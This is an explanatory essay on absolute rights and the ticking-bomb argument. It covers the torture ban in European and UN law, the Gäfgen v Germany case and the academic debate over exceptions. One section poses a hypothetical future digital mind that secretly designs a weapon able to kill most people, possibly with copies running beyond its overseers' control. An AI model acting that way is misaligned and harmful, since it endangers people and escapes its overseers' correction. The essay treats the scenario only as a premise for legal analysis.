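# Ticking-bomb arguments against absolute rights, and what the torture ban implies for reading minds suspected of designing weapons

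## Absolute rights, the ticking-bomb case and the reading of digital minds

International human rights law bans torture without exception. A state may not torture in wartime, during an insurrection or to save lives, and an official who tortures cannot justify it by citing a superior's orders. The standard argument against an absolute ban is the ticking-bomb case, a hypothetical in which torturing a captive is the only way to stop an imminent mass killing. Some philosophers think the case shows that the ban is wrong in principle, while others think it has almost nothing to do with real interrogations.

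An argument of the same form applies to digital minds, which are minds that run on computers. They could be emulated brains (computer models detailed enough to think as the original brains did) or AI systems. The argument assumes that such a mind has moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. Suppose one of these minds may be designing a weapon that could kill most people, and its overseers could find out by examining its internal states. A rule against looking then seems hard to defend, even for someone who believes freedom of thought is absolute. The argument concerns minds that may exist in the future, not present AI systems.

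### Absolute, qualified and non-derogable rights

An absolute right is one that no competing interest, however large, can lawfully outweigh. A qualified right is one that the state may limit by law when the limit is necessary and proportionate. Derogation is a state's formal suspension of some of its treaty duties during a public emergency, and a non-derogable right is one that the state cannot suspend in this way. Non-derogability is separate from absoluteness, though people often confuse the two.

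Article 3 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), better known as the European Convention on Human Rights, bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment (together, ill-treatment) in a single sentence that lists no exceptions. The second paragraph of Article 8, which covers private life, home and correspondence, allows a public authority to interfere if the law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for national security, public safety, the prevention of crime or a handful of other aims. Police who tap a suspected bomber's phone can rely on that paragraph, but nothing in the Convention allows them to torture the suspect.

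Article 15 lets a state depart from its duties in war, or in another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", as far as the situation strictly requires and its other international obligations allow. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases under the Convention, has left governments a good deal of room to decide that an emergency exists. According to its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the court accepted terrorism in Northern Ireland, the threat of attacks in Britain after 11 September 2001 and the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016 as emergencies, but not a round of post-election demonstrations in Yerevan. A government that had learned of a nuclear device in its capital would very likely pass the test. It still could not suspend Article 3, because Article 15(2) allows no derogation from that article, from the bans on slavery and on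 punishment without law or, apart from deaths in lawful acts of war, from the right to life.

The dedicated treaty on torture is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984). Article 1 defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally, for a purpose such as getting information, with at least the acquiescence of a public official. Under Article 2(2), "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify it, whether war, the threat of war, political instability or any other public emergency. The UN Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the treaty, reads that paragraph as making the ban absolute and non-derogable. Article 16 adds a duty to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. Because Article 1 requires severe pain or suffering, a method of reading digital minds that caused neither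 would fall outside it, however intrusive it was.

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) sets out many of the same rights for states worldwide. Article 7 bans torture and other ill-treatment, and also medical or scientific experiments on people who have not freely consented. Article 17 protects privacy, but only from "arbitrary or unlawful interference", so it permits a lawful and well-founded search. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 4(2) forbids states to derogate from several articles, including Articles 7 and 18 but not Article 17.

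Not every right on such a list is absolute. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) illustrates this with Article 18, which is non-derogable, so a state cannot suspend it even in an emergency. Its third paragraph nevertheless lets states limit how people manifest a religion or belief where this is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights, and states can still use these limits during an emergency.

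The right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights is non-derogable, but the article permits killing where force is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence. Police may therefore shoot a bomber dead to prevent a detonation, but they may not torture the same bomber in a cell to learn where the device is.

A right can also be absolute but derogable. Article 9 of the European Convention lets states limit only the manifestation of religion or belief, so it allows no limits on unexpressed thought. But Article 9 is missing from Article 15(2), which lists the rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency. Read literally, the Convention lets a European state suspend freedom of thought in an emergency, although the state could never limit it in normal times. In practice a state probably could not do this, because a derogation must respect its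 other international obligations, and a state that has also joined the Covenant has promised never to derogate from the Covenant's Article 18.

| Right | Limits in normal times | Suspension in an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom from ill-treatment (European Convention, Art. 3; Covenant, Art. 7) | None | Never |
| Life (Art. 2; Art. 6) | European Convention: lethal force if absolutely necessary. Covenant: no "arbitrary" killing | Never, except for lawful acts of war under the European Convention |
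| Unexpressed thought (Art. 9; Art. 18) | None | European Convention: possible on the text. Covenant: never |
| Manifesting a religion or belief (Art. 9; Art. 18) | By law, where necessary | European Convention: possible on the text. Covenant: never |
| Private life (Art. 8; Art. 17) | By law, where justified | Possible |

The reasons for putting the two rights on the Covenant's list also differ. The UN Human Rights Committee says torture is listed partly because the ban is peremptory, meaning that no treaty can release a state from it. It says Article 18 is listed because it "can never become necessary" to derogate from that right in an emergency. This was safe enough to say in 2001, when no government could read a mind and so none gave up much by promising not to. But it is a claim about what emergencies require, and the digital-mind case is meant to describe an emergency in which that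 claim is false.

Lawyers call the protected core of Article 18 the *forum internum*, the inner sphere of thought and belief. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, contrasts it with the *forum externum*, the outward expression of thoughts and beliefs, which states may limit. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) allows no limits on the inner sphere and adds that no one can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. But the committee bases the rule against compelled disclosure on two articles, one of which is Article 17, the qualified right to privacy, so it is not clear that extracting a thought always breaches an absolute right. ODIHR leaves open when mental privacy needs absolute protection and when qualified protection would be enough. Roberts (2019), in a doctoral thesis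 on Article 9, challenges the sharp division between absolute protection for inner belief and qualified protection for its expression. Courts have seldom had to decide these questions, probably in part because it is hard to tell when a state has violated something unobservable, as *The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) suggests. The first substantive UN report on the right dates only from 2021.

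### The ticking-bomb case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* gives a typical modern version of the ticking-bomb case. Terrorists have planted a small nuclear device in London that is about to go off, killing thousands and leaving a large part of the city uninhabitable for decades. The police are holding the group's leader, whom they have linked to the attack through intercepted calls and emails. The leader refuses to talk, the police have run out of other sources, and there is no time to evacuate. Torture is illegal and the police do not normally use it. *Torture* concludes that torturing the leader would still have a substantial moral justification.

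The argument in its pure form needs four stipulations:

- The bomb is real.
- The captive is the right person and knows where it is.
- Torture will make the captive talk in time.
- Nothing else will work.

The London story is a little weaker than this, because the police know only that they have a reasonable chance of getting an answer. It also includes guilt, which the list leaves out. The leader planned the attack and, by staying silent, is still carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a real difference between the leader and a bystander who happens to know where the bomb is and won't tell. A strict utilitarian, who counts only the lives saved and the suffering caused, has trouble explaining why that difference should matter.

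Critics think the story relies on further hidden assumptions. In *Torture & Ticking Bombs*, the political theorist Edward Hall sets out the objections of the philosopher Henry Shue. Shue objects that the case assumes the torture is a rare one-off and leaves out the institution behind it. Untrained torturers are unlikely to get much information, so a state that wants the option of torture needs trained staff and a bureaucracy to run them. Real emergencies also tend to be smaller and less clear-cut than the London one. In 2002, for example, German police threatened a kidnapper in the hope of saving a child, which led to the case *Gäfgen v Germany*.

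The argument predates the time bomb. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, described a similar case in a manuscript on torture from about 1804, which W. L. and P. E. Twining published in 1973. He imagined that criminals were torturing a hundred innocent people and that a prisoner could help the authorities rescue them. He required only as much certainty as would justify an arrest, which is much less than the modern case stipulates.

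Bombs became part of the argument for torture during the Algerian war of 1954 to 1962. French paratroopers tortured many prisoners in Algiers in 1957, when the independence movement was bombing cafés, and officers defended the practice as a way of finding bombs before they exploded. Jean Lartéguy's novel *Les Centurions* (1960) dramatised that defence and brought it to many readers.

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, brought the ticking-bomb case into academic philosophy in a 1973 article on "dirty hands", the idea that a political leader may have to do something truly wrong to govern well. In Walzer's story, as Hall retells it, a newly elected politician must decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows where bombs are hidden around the city. Walzer thought that the politician should give the order while still believing that torture is "wrong,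 indeed abominable, not just sometimes, but always". Nothing in his story makes the torture lawful, but politicians now use the example differently. Boris Johnson and Theresa May, both former British prime ministers, invoked ticking bombs before a parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture or other cruel treatment.

### The digital-mind case

The parallel case involves a future digital mind and its overseers, perhaps a company or a government agency. The overseers suspect that the mind is designing a weapon able to kill most people. They can find out by mind reading, which means examining a mind's internal states without its consent to learn what it thinks or intends.

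No existing treaty covers the reading of digital minds. The United Nations covenant grants its rights to "individuals" and, in the article on life, to "every human being", and its drafters did not have software in mind. The comparison is about what would follow if digital minds had the same rights as people.

The stipulation that the method works carries over, and becomes simpler. A captive under torture still has to speak, and may lie, whereas mind reading, as the case describes it, gets the answer without the mind's cooperation (real techniques may not be able to do this). The stipulation that nothing else will work also carries over, but it needs more defending. Nobody can evacuate London in an hour, but overseers can perhaps pause a program, which would stop the mind from designing anything. One therefore has to add that a pause would come too late, for instance because the design is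 finished and already beyond the overseers' control, or because copies of the mind are running somewhere else.

The London police know that there is a bomb and that their captive helped to plant it. The overseers have only a suspicion, and they would read the mind partly to find out whether there is any weapon at all. In that respect, the case is closer to searching a suspect's house than to interrogating a known terrorist. The London argument also relies heavily on the captive's guilt, whereas the mind may be innocent. A mistaken reading does seem less harmful than mistaken torture, because an innocent mind would be cleared and might lose only its privacy, while an innocent captive would be injured.

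Mind reading also need not cause any pain, and the mind might never notice it. The reading would then fall outside the definition of torture in the United Nations convention, although a lawyer could still argue that it was degrading treatment under Article 16 of that convention or Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Overseers could copy a digital mind and read the copy while the original carried on undisturbed, which interrogators in the ticking-bomb case can't do with a suspect. If the original has moral status, a running copy presumably has it too, so this only moves the intrusion to a new subject. A stored copy that nobody runs is a harder case, because it isn't thinking while the overseers inspect it, yet they still learn what the original thinks.

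Mind reading also differs from torture in scale. Torture takes a cell, an interrogator and some hours for each captive, while software could search millions of minds at once, most of them under no suspicion. Shue worried that torture would not stay rare once a state had approved it. Mind reading might not be rare even at first, since reading every mind all the time might be both the cheapest policy and the one most likely to catch a weapon early. The stakes are also larger, because the bomb in London threatens thousands of people and the weapon could kill most of the people alive.

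None of this changes what an absolute right is. If freedom of thought is absolute, and reading a mind infringes it, then the size of the weapon makes no legal difference, just as the size of the bomb makes none under Article 3. Someone who wants to permit the reading within the law has to deny one of those premises. They could treat the intrusion as a matter of privacy, which is a qualified right, or argue that freedom of thought does not protect weapon designs. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the Convention* (2026) gives the second argument some support, because a conviction must reach a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance" to qualify for protection, and a weapon design is hardly a conviction. But the UN Human Rights Committee reads Article 18 as covering "freedom of thought on all matters", which on its face includes thinking about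 weapons.

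## Gäfgen v Germany: the threat of torture to save a kidnapped child

The constitutional lawyer Smet (2020), in *Gäfgen v. Germany*, calls a 2002 kidnapping in Frankfurt the closest real case to the ticking-bomb scenario, though he notes that others dispute the comparison. A senior police officer had the kidnapper in custody and believed that the child was hidden somewhere and dying, so he ordered a detective to threaten the man with torture. The kidnapper talked within about ten minutes, but the child had been dead for days.

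### The kidnapping and the threat

The European Court of Human Rights' final judgment in the case, *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), is the main record of the events. Magnus Gäfgen was a law student who knew the sister of Jakob von Metzler, the 11-year-old son of a Frankfurt banking family. On 27 September 2002 he lured Jakob to his flat by pretending that the boy's sister had left a jacket there, and suffocated him. He then left a note at the parents' home demanding a million euros for their son's return, drove to a pond near Birstein, about an hour from Frankfurt, and hid the body under a jetty.

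Gäfgen collected the ransom at a tram station at about 1 a.m. on 30 September. The police watched him from then on and arrested him at Frankfurt airport that afternoon. In his flat they found half the money and a note on the planning of the crime, so they had little doubt he was involved. When they asked where Jakob was, Gäfgen first suggested that another kidnapper was holding the boy. Late that night, after half an hour with a lawyer, he named two people and said they had hidden Jakob in a hut by a lake. A police psychologist who watched the questioning called his answers a "pack of lies", according to an account published by the Hoover Institution.

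Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, had first ordered the use of force on the evening of the arrest, and he repeated the order twice the next morning. His heads of department opposed it and proposed to keep questioning Gäfgen and to confront him with Jakob's family. Daschner then ordered a detective, Ennigkeit, to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain. If the threat failed, a specially trained officer would arrive by helicopter and inflict the pain without leaving marks, and a police doctor had agreed to supervise.

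Early on 1 October Ennigkeit delivered the threat, and after about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where the body was. He later alleged that Ennigkeit had also hit him, shaken him so that his head struck a wall, and threatened him with rape by other prisoners. Doctors found bruises, but Jakob's parents, who intervened in the Strasbourg case, pointed to a book in which Gäfgen had blamed his injuries on the arrest. The court did not find the additional allegations proven beyond reasonable doubt.

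Daschner also told another officer to obtain a "truth serum", and Ennigkeit told Gäfgen that he would be given it, although the police never used one. This part of the case is closest to mind reading, because such a drug is supposed to get an answer whether or not the suspect decides to give it. German law bans drugs and hypnosis in questioning, as well as ill-treatment. The European court mentioned the serum only as one of the means by which Daschner meant to carry out his threat, so its judgment does not settle whether a painless drug would have breached Article 3 on its own.

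The police drove Gäfgen to the pond and filmed him pointing out the place. On the way back he confessed to the killing and led them to Jakob's clothes, schoolbooks and backpack, and to the typewriter he had used for the ransom note. In a note for the police file that same day, Daschner admitted what he had ordered. He explained that Jakob, if still alive, had been in great danger from hunger and the weather, and that the threat was meant only to save him, not to build a criminal case.

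### The German courts

Gäfgen's trial opened at the Frankfurt Regional Court on 9 April 2003. His lawyer asked the judges to abandon it, or at least to exclude everything the police had learned because of the threat. The judges agreed that the threat had violated German criminal procedure, the constitution and Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but they refused to abandon the trial.

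The judges did exclude every statement Gäfgen had made before the trial, including confessions to a prosecutor and a judge weeks or months after the threat. They thought the threat was still affecting him, because nobody had told him that the prosecution could not use his earlier statements. But they admitted the physical evidence. They weighed the threat against the murder of a child and decided that it would be disproportionate to exclude the body, the autopsy and what followed from them. The court therefore balanced interests when deciding which evidence to admit, although the law had forbidden the police to do so when interrogating him.

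The next day Gäfgen confessed in court to the killing, and at the end of the trial he admitted that he had planned it from the start. On 28 July 2003 the court convicted him of murder and kidnapping and sentenced him to life imprisonment. It also found his guilt particularly grave, which can delay release beyond the usual fifteen years. Germany's highest criminal court dismissed his appeal in 2004, and the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear his complaint.

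In December 2004 the Regional Court convicted Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting a subordinate to commit it. It rejected a necessity defence, the plea that an unlawful act was the only way to prevent a greater harm, because the German constitution protects human dignity absolutely and allows no balancing. But it only cautioned the officers and set fines of 3,600 and 10,800 euros, payable only if they offended again during a probation period. The judges gave many reasons for leniency, including that both men had wanted only to save Jakob and were exhausted and under great pressure, and that Daschner had openly recorded what he did. They counted against the officers that Daschner had not acted on impulse and that the threat had put the murder conviction at risk. Daschner later became head of the police headquarters for technology, logistics and administration.

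### The two judgments in Strasbourg

Gäfgen had complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2005. In June 2008 a chamber of seven judges held that the threat was inhuman treatment but that Germany had remedied it, because its courts had acknowledged the breach, convicted the officers and excluded the coerced statements. The chamber therefore ruled that Gäfgen could no longer claim to be a victim. It also found that his trial had been fair, and decided both points by six votes to one.

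Gäfgen then asked for a hearing before the Grand Chamber, a larger panel of seventeen judges, which gave judgment on 1 June 2010. The German government conceded that it had breached Article 3, and the judges who dissented on Article 3 also accepted that the treatment was inhuman. In paragraph 107 the court accepted that the officers were trying to save a child's life, but held that officials may not use ill-treatment "even in circumstances where the life of an individual is at risk", or in an emergency that threatens the whole nation. The court allowed no exceptions and no balancing of interests, whatever the suspect had done.

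Gäfgen rules out the ticking-bomb argument in European law. The officers lost because their purpose of saving life carried no weight, so having more lives at stake would not have changed the outcome.

The court did not classify the threat as torture, although it accepted that a threat of torture can amount to torture because fear of physical pain can be a form of mental torture. The classification depends on how severe the pressure was and how much suffering it caused. Gäfgen was in custody and apparently handcuffed, and the threat was deliberate and immediate and caused him considerable fear and anguish. But it lasted about ten minutes, and he produced no medical evidence of lasting psychological harm. The judges compared his treatment with earlier cases of torture and concluded that it was not cruel enough to be torture, but they did not explain which of these facts was decisive.

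Mavronicola, a human rights lawyer writing on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2022), argues that an absolute ban can depend on such details because context is relevant to whether treatment is inhuman or degrading in the first place. For example, a person's deep religious faith is relevant to whether forcing them to burn a sacred text is degrading. If the treatment is inhuman or degrading, nothing can justify it. This distinction between classifying treatment and justifying it is sound, but the court did not make it easy to apply, since its factors for judging severity include the motive behind the treatment and the tension of the moment.

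The Grand Chamber disagreed with the chamber and held that Gäfgen was still a victim. Under its case law, a person loses victim status when the state has acknowledged the breach and given adequate redress. For deliberate ill-treatment, redress requires a proper investigation, suitable punishment and at least a chance of compensation. Germany had acknowledged the breach and prosecuted the officers quickly enough. But the court called their fines "almost token" and thought they would not deter officials in similar situations. It had previously said that states should dismiss officers convicted of ill-treatment, yet one of these officers had become chief of a police authority. The German courts had also still not ruled on Gäfgen's compensation claim after more than three years.

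The court nevertheless upheld the fairness of the trial. Unlike Article 3, the right to a fair trial in Article 6 is not absolute, so the judges examined how the breach of Article 3 had affected the trial. Their earlier cases had established that a trial is unfair if it uses confessions obtained by any kind of ill-treatment or incriminating physical evidence obtained by torture. Those cases had not settled whether the same was true of physical evidence obtained by inhuman treatment short of torture, so the classification of the threat mattered a great deal. The Grand Chamber held that such evidence makes a trial unfair only if it affects the conviction or the sentence.

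The European Court of Human Rights decided that the evidence obtained through the threat had not affected Gäfgen's conviction. The German judges had based the murder conviction on his confession in court and had used the autopsy and the tyre tracks at the pond only to check it. By the time he confessed, he had a lawyer and knew that his earlier statements were excluded, and he said that he was confessing out of remorse. The prosecution also had evidence obtained independently of the threat, including the ransom money and the planning note. The European Court held that this broke the causal chain between the threat and the conviction.

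Both main votes were eleven to six, with different judges dissenting each time. Judge Casadevall and five others thought that Gäfgen was no longer a victim, because Germany had admitted the breach and punished the officers. In their view, it was not for the Strasbourg court to decide how large the fines should have been. The other six, led by Judge Rozakis, thought that the trial had been unfair. Gäfgen had confessed only after failing to get the evidence excluded, and had confessed fully only after the prosecution had presented all of it. The prosecutors had argued that the confession "was worth nothing" because it admitted what they had already proved. These judges wanted a simple rule that a court may never admit evidence obtained by breaching Article 3. They also asked why, if a later confession can make a trial fair after inhuman treatment, it could not do so after torture.

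Only five of the seventeen judges were therefore in the majority on both questions. The court's reasoning about the fines also had less support than the vote suggests. Three of the eleven judges who considered Gäfgen a victim wrote that the right redress was to exclude the evidence, and they doubted that harsher sentences deter. That leaves eight judges, one short of a majority, who accepted the court's reasoning.

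### Compensation and the attempt to reopen the trial

Gäfgen had asked the Grand Chamber for a retrial rather than damages. It found no basis for a retrial, but awarded him 1,723.40 euros towards his costs by ten votes to seven.

Gäfgen applied for legal aid to claim compensation in Germany. The Frankfurt Court of Appeal refused it in 2007, partly because it considered the threat negligible compared with the trauma of having killed a child, and partly because it thought the officers' convictions had already given him satisfaction. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that decision in February 2008. It held that whether a criminal conviction is enough to make up for a violation of human dignity was a hard legal question, and that no court should settle it while deciding on legal aid.

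On 4 August 2011 the Frankfurt Regional Court ordered the state of Hesse to pay Gäfgen just over 3,000 euros. *Killer compensated* (Connor, 2011), a report for the German broadcaster DW, says he had sought at least 10,000. The judges agreed that the threat had violated his dignity but did not accept that it had traumatised him. They attributed any trauma to "the experience of killing the victim", according to the Irish Examiner's *Murderer awarded €3k after police threatened violence*. Gäfgen also had to pay most of the costs of the case, CBS News reported in *Convicted child killer nets damages in Germany*. A police union called the result "emotionally difficult to endure", and a victims' group called it incomprehensible from a victim's point of view.

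Hesse appealed and lost on 10 October 2012, according to Schmid's (2023) chronology of the litigation in *Recht und/oder Gerechtigkeit?*. The state therefore had to pay compensation for the threat. A court in Darmstadt had refused to reopen the murder trial in November 2011, and the Frankfurt Court of Appeal upheld that refusal in June 2012, so the conviction stood.

### How far the case resembles the ticking bomb

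The danger in the ticking-bomb argument is real by stipulation. In Frankfurt, however, Jakob had died before his parents received the ransom note, so no interrogation on 1 October could have saved him. Daschner could not have known this, though in his own note he allowed for the possibility that Jakob was dead. Any official who uses torture to save a life has to act on a belief that may likewise be wrong.

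Commentators disagree about whether the belief was reasonable. The philosopher David Luban thinks the police should have realised that Gäfgen was refusing to reveal the hiding place because he had killed the boy. Greer (2015), in *Is the Prohibition against Torture, Cruel, Inhuman and Degrading Treatment Really ‘Absolute’*, replies that the hostage was more likely to be alive because the kidnapping was for ransom. Both points have some force, and a police officer at the time could hardly have reliably quantified either.

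The police had the right man, and he did know where Jakob was. The threat also produced a true answer within minutes, after a night of lies. But nobody had shown that it was the only method left. Daschner's heads of department had two other proposals, and Luban suggests a third, offering Gäfgen immunity from prosecution for murder. These might have failed, since Gäfgen was a determined liar, and Daschner thought Jakob had very little time. Yet Daschner first ordered force on the day of the arrest, when the police could not have exhausted the alternatives.

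The case otherwise favoured the police, since they had watched their suspect collect the ransom, but two of the four stipulations still did not hold.

### Whether the ban is strictly or virtually absolute

Greer, a professor of human rights at Bristol, believed in the absolute ban until he read the case. He objects that the European judges considered the kidnapper's Article 3 rights and ignored the child's. A boy left to die in a hiding place also suffers inhuman treatment. If both have an absolute right to be free of it, and the police can protect one person's right only by violating the other's, then one of the rights has to give way. Greer concludes that the ban can be only "virtually" absolute, meaning it holds in all but the rarest cases.

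He gives three reasons for preferring the child. A kidnapped child probably suffers much more than a man who hears threats for ten minutes. The kidnapper created the whole crisis, without any justification. And the law already lets the police kill a kidnapper if that is the only way to free a living hostage, so it seems strange that they may not frighten one. Greer would allow the threat under these conditions:

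- The suspect was involved in the kidnapping, beyond reasonable doubt.
- The police have no reason to think that the victim is dead, and every reason to think that the victim is suffering ill-treatment and probably in danger of imminent death.
- Compelling evidence shows that the suspect knows where the victim is, and the police have adequate reason to expect an answer under pressure.
- The police only threaten torture and do not carry it out.
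- They have tried every other reasonable option.
- The officers stand trial afterwards, and the court gives them a lenient sentence, or possibly none if the victim is rescued.

The Frankfurt threat fails the condition about other options, so the case that changed Greer's mind falls outside the exception he drew from it. Limiting the exception to threats is also hard to sustain. Luban objects that Daschner meant to carry out his threat if Gäfgen stayed silent, which in Luban's view removes the difference between threat and torture. Greer answers that the European court distinguishes the two. But if the law allowed the police to threaten torture and never to use it, a suspect who knew the law, such as a law student like Gäfgen, could ignore the threat.

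In the third reason, Greer treats killing and threatening as points on one scale of harm. Smet recalls a different approach from a class taught by Manfred Nowak, then the UN's expert on torture. Nowak asked his students to compare a police officer who shoots a fleeing suspect in the leg with one who puts out a cigarette on the hand of a suspect in custody. The bullet may do more damage, but Nowak wanted them to consider whether the prisoner's powerlessness matters at least as much as the injury. A handcuffed kidnapper in a police station is powerless in that way, unlike one still holding a hostage.

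In his own reply to Greer, published in 2013, Smet argued that the conflict was between the kidnapper's right not to be ill-treated and the child's right to life, not between two Article 3 rights. On that reading, Article 3 remains absolute because it never has to give way to another claim under the same article.

Mavronicola (2017), in *Is the prohibition against torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment absolute*, goes further and denies that the law contains a conflict. A state has a negative duty not to ill-treat anyone and a positive duty to take reasonable steps to protect people from ill-treatment or killing by others. The negative duty has no exceptions, but the positive one has limits. For example, a state does not have to give every citizen a bodyguard, because it lacks the resources and because constant protection would invade people's privacy. In Jakob's case the positive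 duty required the police to send out search parties, question Gäfgen, search his home and later seek to hold him to account, but it did not require them to torture him.

Daschner seems to have understood the duty differently. In a memorandum that the Hoover Institution quotes, he wrote that the police had to take "all measures in their power to save the child's life", within the bounds of proportionality. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that Germany had a duty to protect life, but held that this duty never obliges a state to breach Article 3. Mavronicola argues that if the child's right required the threat, the family of a kidnapped child could sue the police for failing to torture a suspect, and she doubts that Greer would accept that.

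Mavronicola has the stronger legal argument. She shows that a state can obey both duties at once by doing everything short of ill-treatment. But the positive duty stops there only because the law already treats the ban as absolute, so her argument cannot also prove that the ban ought to be absolute. She accepts that the moral debate about ticking bombs remains open.

The same reasoning gives different answers about a future digital mind, depending on which right reading it would breach. If the right were absolute, the state's duty to protect people from a weapon would not extend to reading the mind. If the right were only a qualified one, such as privacy, the state might be obliged to read the mind, since that could be one of the reasonable steps that the duty to protect life requires.

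Mavronicola separates whether a state has broken human rights law from how far an individual official deserves punishment. A court can find that the state broke the law and still accept that the official has a good excuse. Greer's last condition, a trial followed by a lenient sentence, is close to what the Frankfurt court did, and it resembles an excuse for the officer more than an exception to the ban. The Grand Chamber helped to confuse the two questions when it based its finding that Germany had failed to provide redress partly on the size of the two officers' fines.

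Neil Graffin, who also replied to Greer in 2017, defended punishment on moral and practical grounds. According to Smet's summary, Graffin thought it wrong to threaten people held for questioning and argued that punishing officers who do it protects the integrity of the criminal justice system. The facts support the practical point, because the threat left the prosecution unable to use any pre-trial confession. In *May a State Torture Suspects to Save the Life of Innocents?*, the criminal lawyer Ambos had compared the German kidnapping with Israeli ticking-bomb cases. He likewise held that states must not relax the ban in advance, even in extreme cases, partly because of how a flexible rule would affect policy.

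In a rejoinder with the same title as his earlier article, *Is the Prohibition against Torture, Cruel, Inhuman and Degrading Treatment Really ‘Absolute’*, Greer (2018) complained that Graffin and Mavronicola had ignored most of his arguments and that he had already dealt with the ones they discussed.

### The charge that the ban was absolute only in words

Other critics thought the courts had done too little to enforce the ban. Two officers had broken what the judges called an absolute rule, and neither had to pay a fine unless he offended again. German law has a more serious offence of coercing statements, which carries at least a year in prison, according to Statewatch's *Legally regulated torture*. The officers may have faced a lesser charge partly because that offence concerns statements in legal proceedings, and Daschner insisted that he had only wanted to find the boy. Even so, the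 offences they were convicted of carried up to five years, by Greer's account.

The ruling on evidence drew more criticism from lawyers. Greer reports that Maffei and Sonenshein thought it one of the court's most perplexing decisions in recent years. Sauer and Trilsch argued that Gäfgen would have escaped conviction altogether if the court had applied the Convention properly, and that the police would have been to blame. Their claim that he would have escaped conviction is hard to reconcile with the trial record. The Frankfurt judges said that they would have convicted him of kidnapping with extortion causing death even without his confession, although they relied partly on the autopsy and the tyre tracks. The six dissenting judges in Strasbourg also thought that a prosecution on such a charge could have gone ahead with untainted evidence.

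The charge is right about incentives. After the judgment, an officer in a similar position would know that the courts would exclude a confession obtained by threats but might admit the body it led to. If Daschner's treatment was typical, the officer could also expect a conviction, a suspended fine and another senior post. An officer who sincerely believed that a child was dying might well accept those consequences.

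But the ban did have effects. The German court convicted both officers even though it believed they had acted to save a life, and Hesse had to compensate Gäfgen, the child's murderer, for ten minutes of threats. Daschner's heads of department repeatedly opposed the order, though the judgment does not say whether they did so because of the law. A heavier sentence would have given officers more reason to obey the ban, but it might not have stopped Daschner, who recorded his own conduct in the file within hours.

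The judgment has had a modest influence on later cases. Smet found 183 later judgments that cite it in connection with Article 3. Ten of them are from the Grand Chamber, and only five of those ten use it in a relevant way. One of the five repeats the rule from *Gäfgen* that a state cannot remedy deliberate ill-treatment by paying compensation alone. Another, *Bouyid v. Belgium*, held that a police officer who slaps a person in custody seriously attacks that person's dignity, even if the person provoked the slap. Smet suggests that *Gäfgen* may have contributed to that ruling, because it would have been hard for the court to overlook a slap after condemning a verbal threat to a kidnapper.

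## The case for an exception when many lives are at stake

The European Court of Human Rights gave no weight to the life that Daschner was trying to save. Philosophers and lawyers who think such a life should count disagree about why and about what the law should say. Several of them believe torture could be right in a ticking-bomb case but would still keep it illegal.

### Bentham's conditions

Bentham judged torture by its effect on total happiness. He held that pain is bad in itself, so a larger good must outweigh it, and the only one he recognised was information that would prevent or stop a serious crime. Just Security's *The Méndez Principles*, an article on new guidelines for interviewing suspects, draws two conditions from his manuscripts: the captive must have the information, and ill-treatment must be the most likely way to get it.

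The 1804 manuscript's case, which involves a hundred torture victims, sets stricter conditions. The courts would be too slow to help. The interrogators act only to rescue the victims, not to punish the prisoner, and trying to rescue them will show whether the prisoner's answer was true.

Bentham also thought torture could be less objectionable than punishment. A judge sentencing a thief has to guess how much suffering will deter others and will often impose too much, whereas torture can stop as soon as the captive answers. But that is true only if the captive has an answer to give. Bentham saw that with an innocent captive, the interrogator "may go on torturing and torturing him without end" (quoted in Just Security).

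In the 1770s Bentham's conditions for allowing torture had been much looser. His favourite example then was a man caught setting fire to a house, who would be put on the rack until he named an accomplice. Bentham would also have allowed torture for highwaymen and housebreakers, but not for people accused of treason or sedition, since they might be the people's best defenders against a bad government. By 1804 he was citing Ireland, where Britain had put down a rebellion six years earlier, as a place where something like his example had occurred. Modern writers who want an exception to the torture ban would apply it to suspects similar to those he had first wanted to protect.

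Jeremy Bentham never published his arguments for torture. Philip Schofield, who edits his collected works, presumes that Bentham gave up advocating it. The Twinings printed three sentences of his 1804 manuscript in a footnote. Those sentences became well known after 2001 as a precedent for legalised torture.

A utilitarian can allow for uncertainty by multiplying the number of victims by the chance of saving them. If there is a one-in-five chance that the captive knows where the hundred victims are and will say so, torture can be expected to save twenty people. Just Security argues that a utilitarian should oppose torture because interrogators always act on suspicion, so Bentham's first condition can never be fully met. But to reject torture in this case, a utilitarian would have to point to other harms, such as the torture of innocent people under the same policy. Bentham recognized such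 harms and warned that torture could help to establish a tyranny.

### Allhoff's argument against theories that forbid torture

In *A Defense of Torture*, the philosopher Allhoff (2005) tries to avoid choosing between moral theories. He argues that if one of several theories must be true, and all of them permit torture in the same case, then torture is permissible in that case whichever theory is true.

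Allhoff's version of the ticking-bomb case is stricter than the London story, because the police are certain of every stipulation and that torture will produce no false details. He offers these conditions as sufficient for torture to be permissible, not as necessary. If real cases never meet them, that doesn't settle whether torture is permissible in those cases.

He then argues that several moral theories allow the torture. Utilitarianism permits it if enough lives are at stake. A theory of rights permits it if the aim is to have as few violations as possible. A virtuous person would face a tragic dilemma, in which every option involves some vice, and would choose torture as less vicious than letting many people die. People agreeing on rules for their society would accept an exception because each of them is much more likely to be near a bomb than to plant one.

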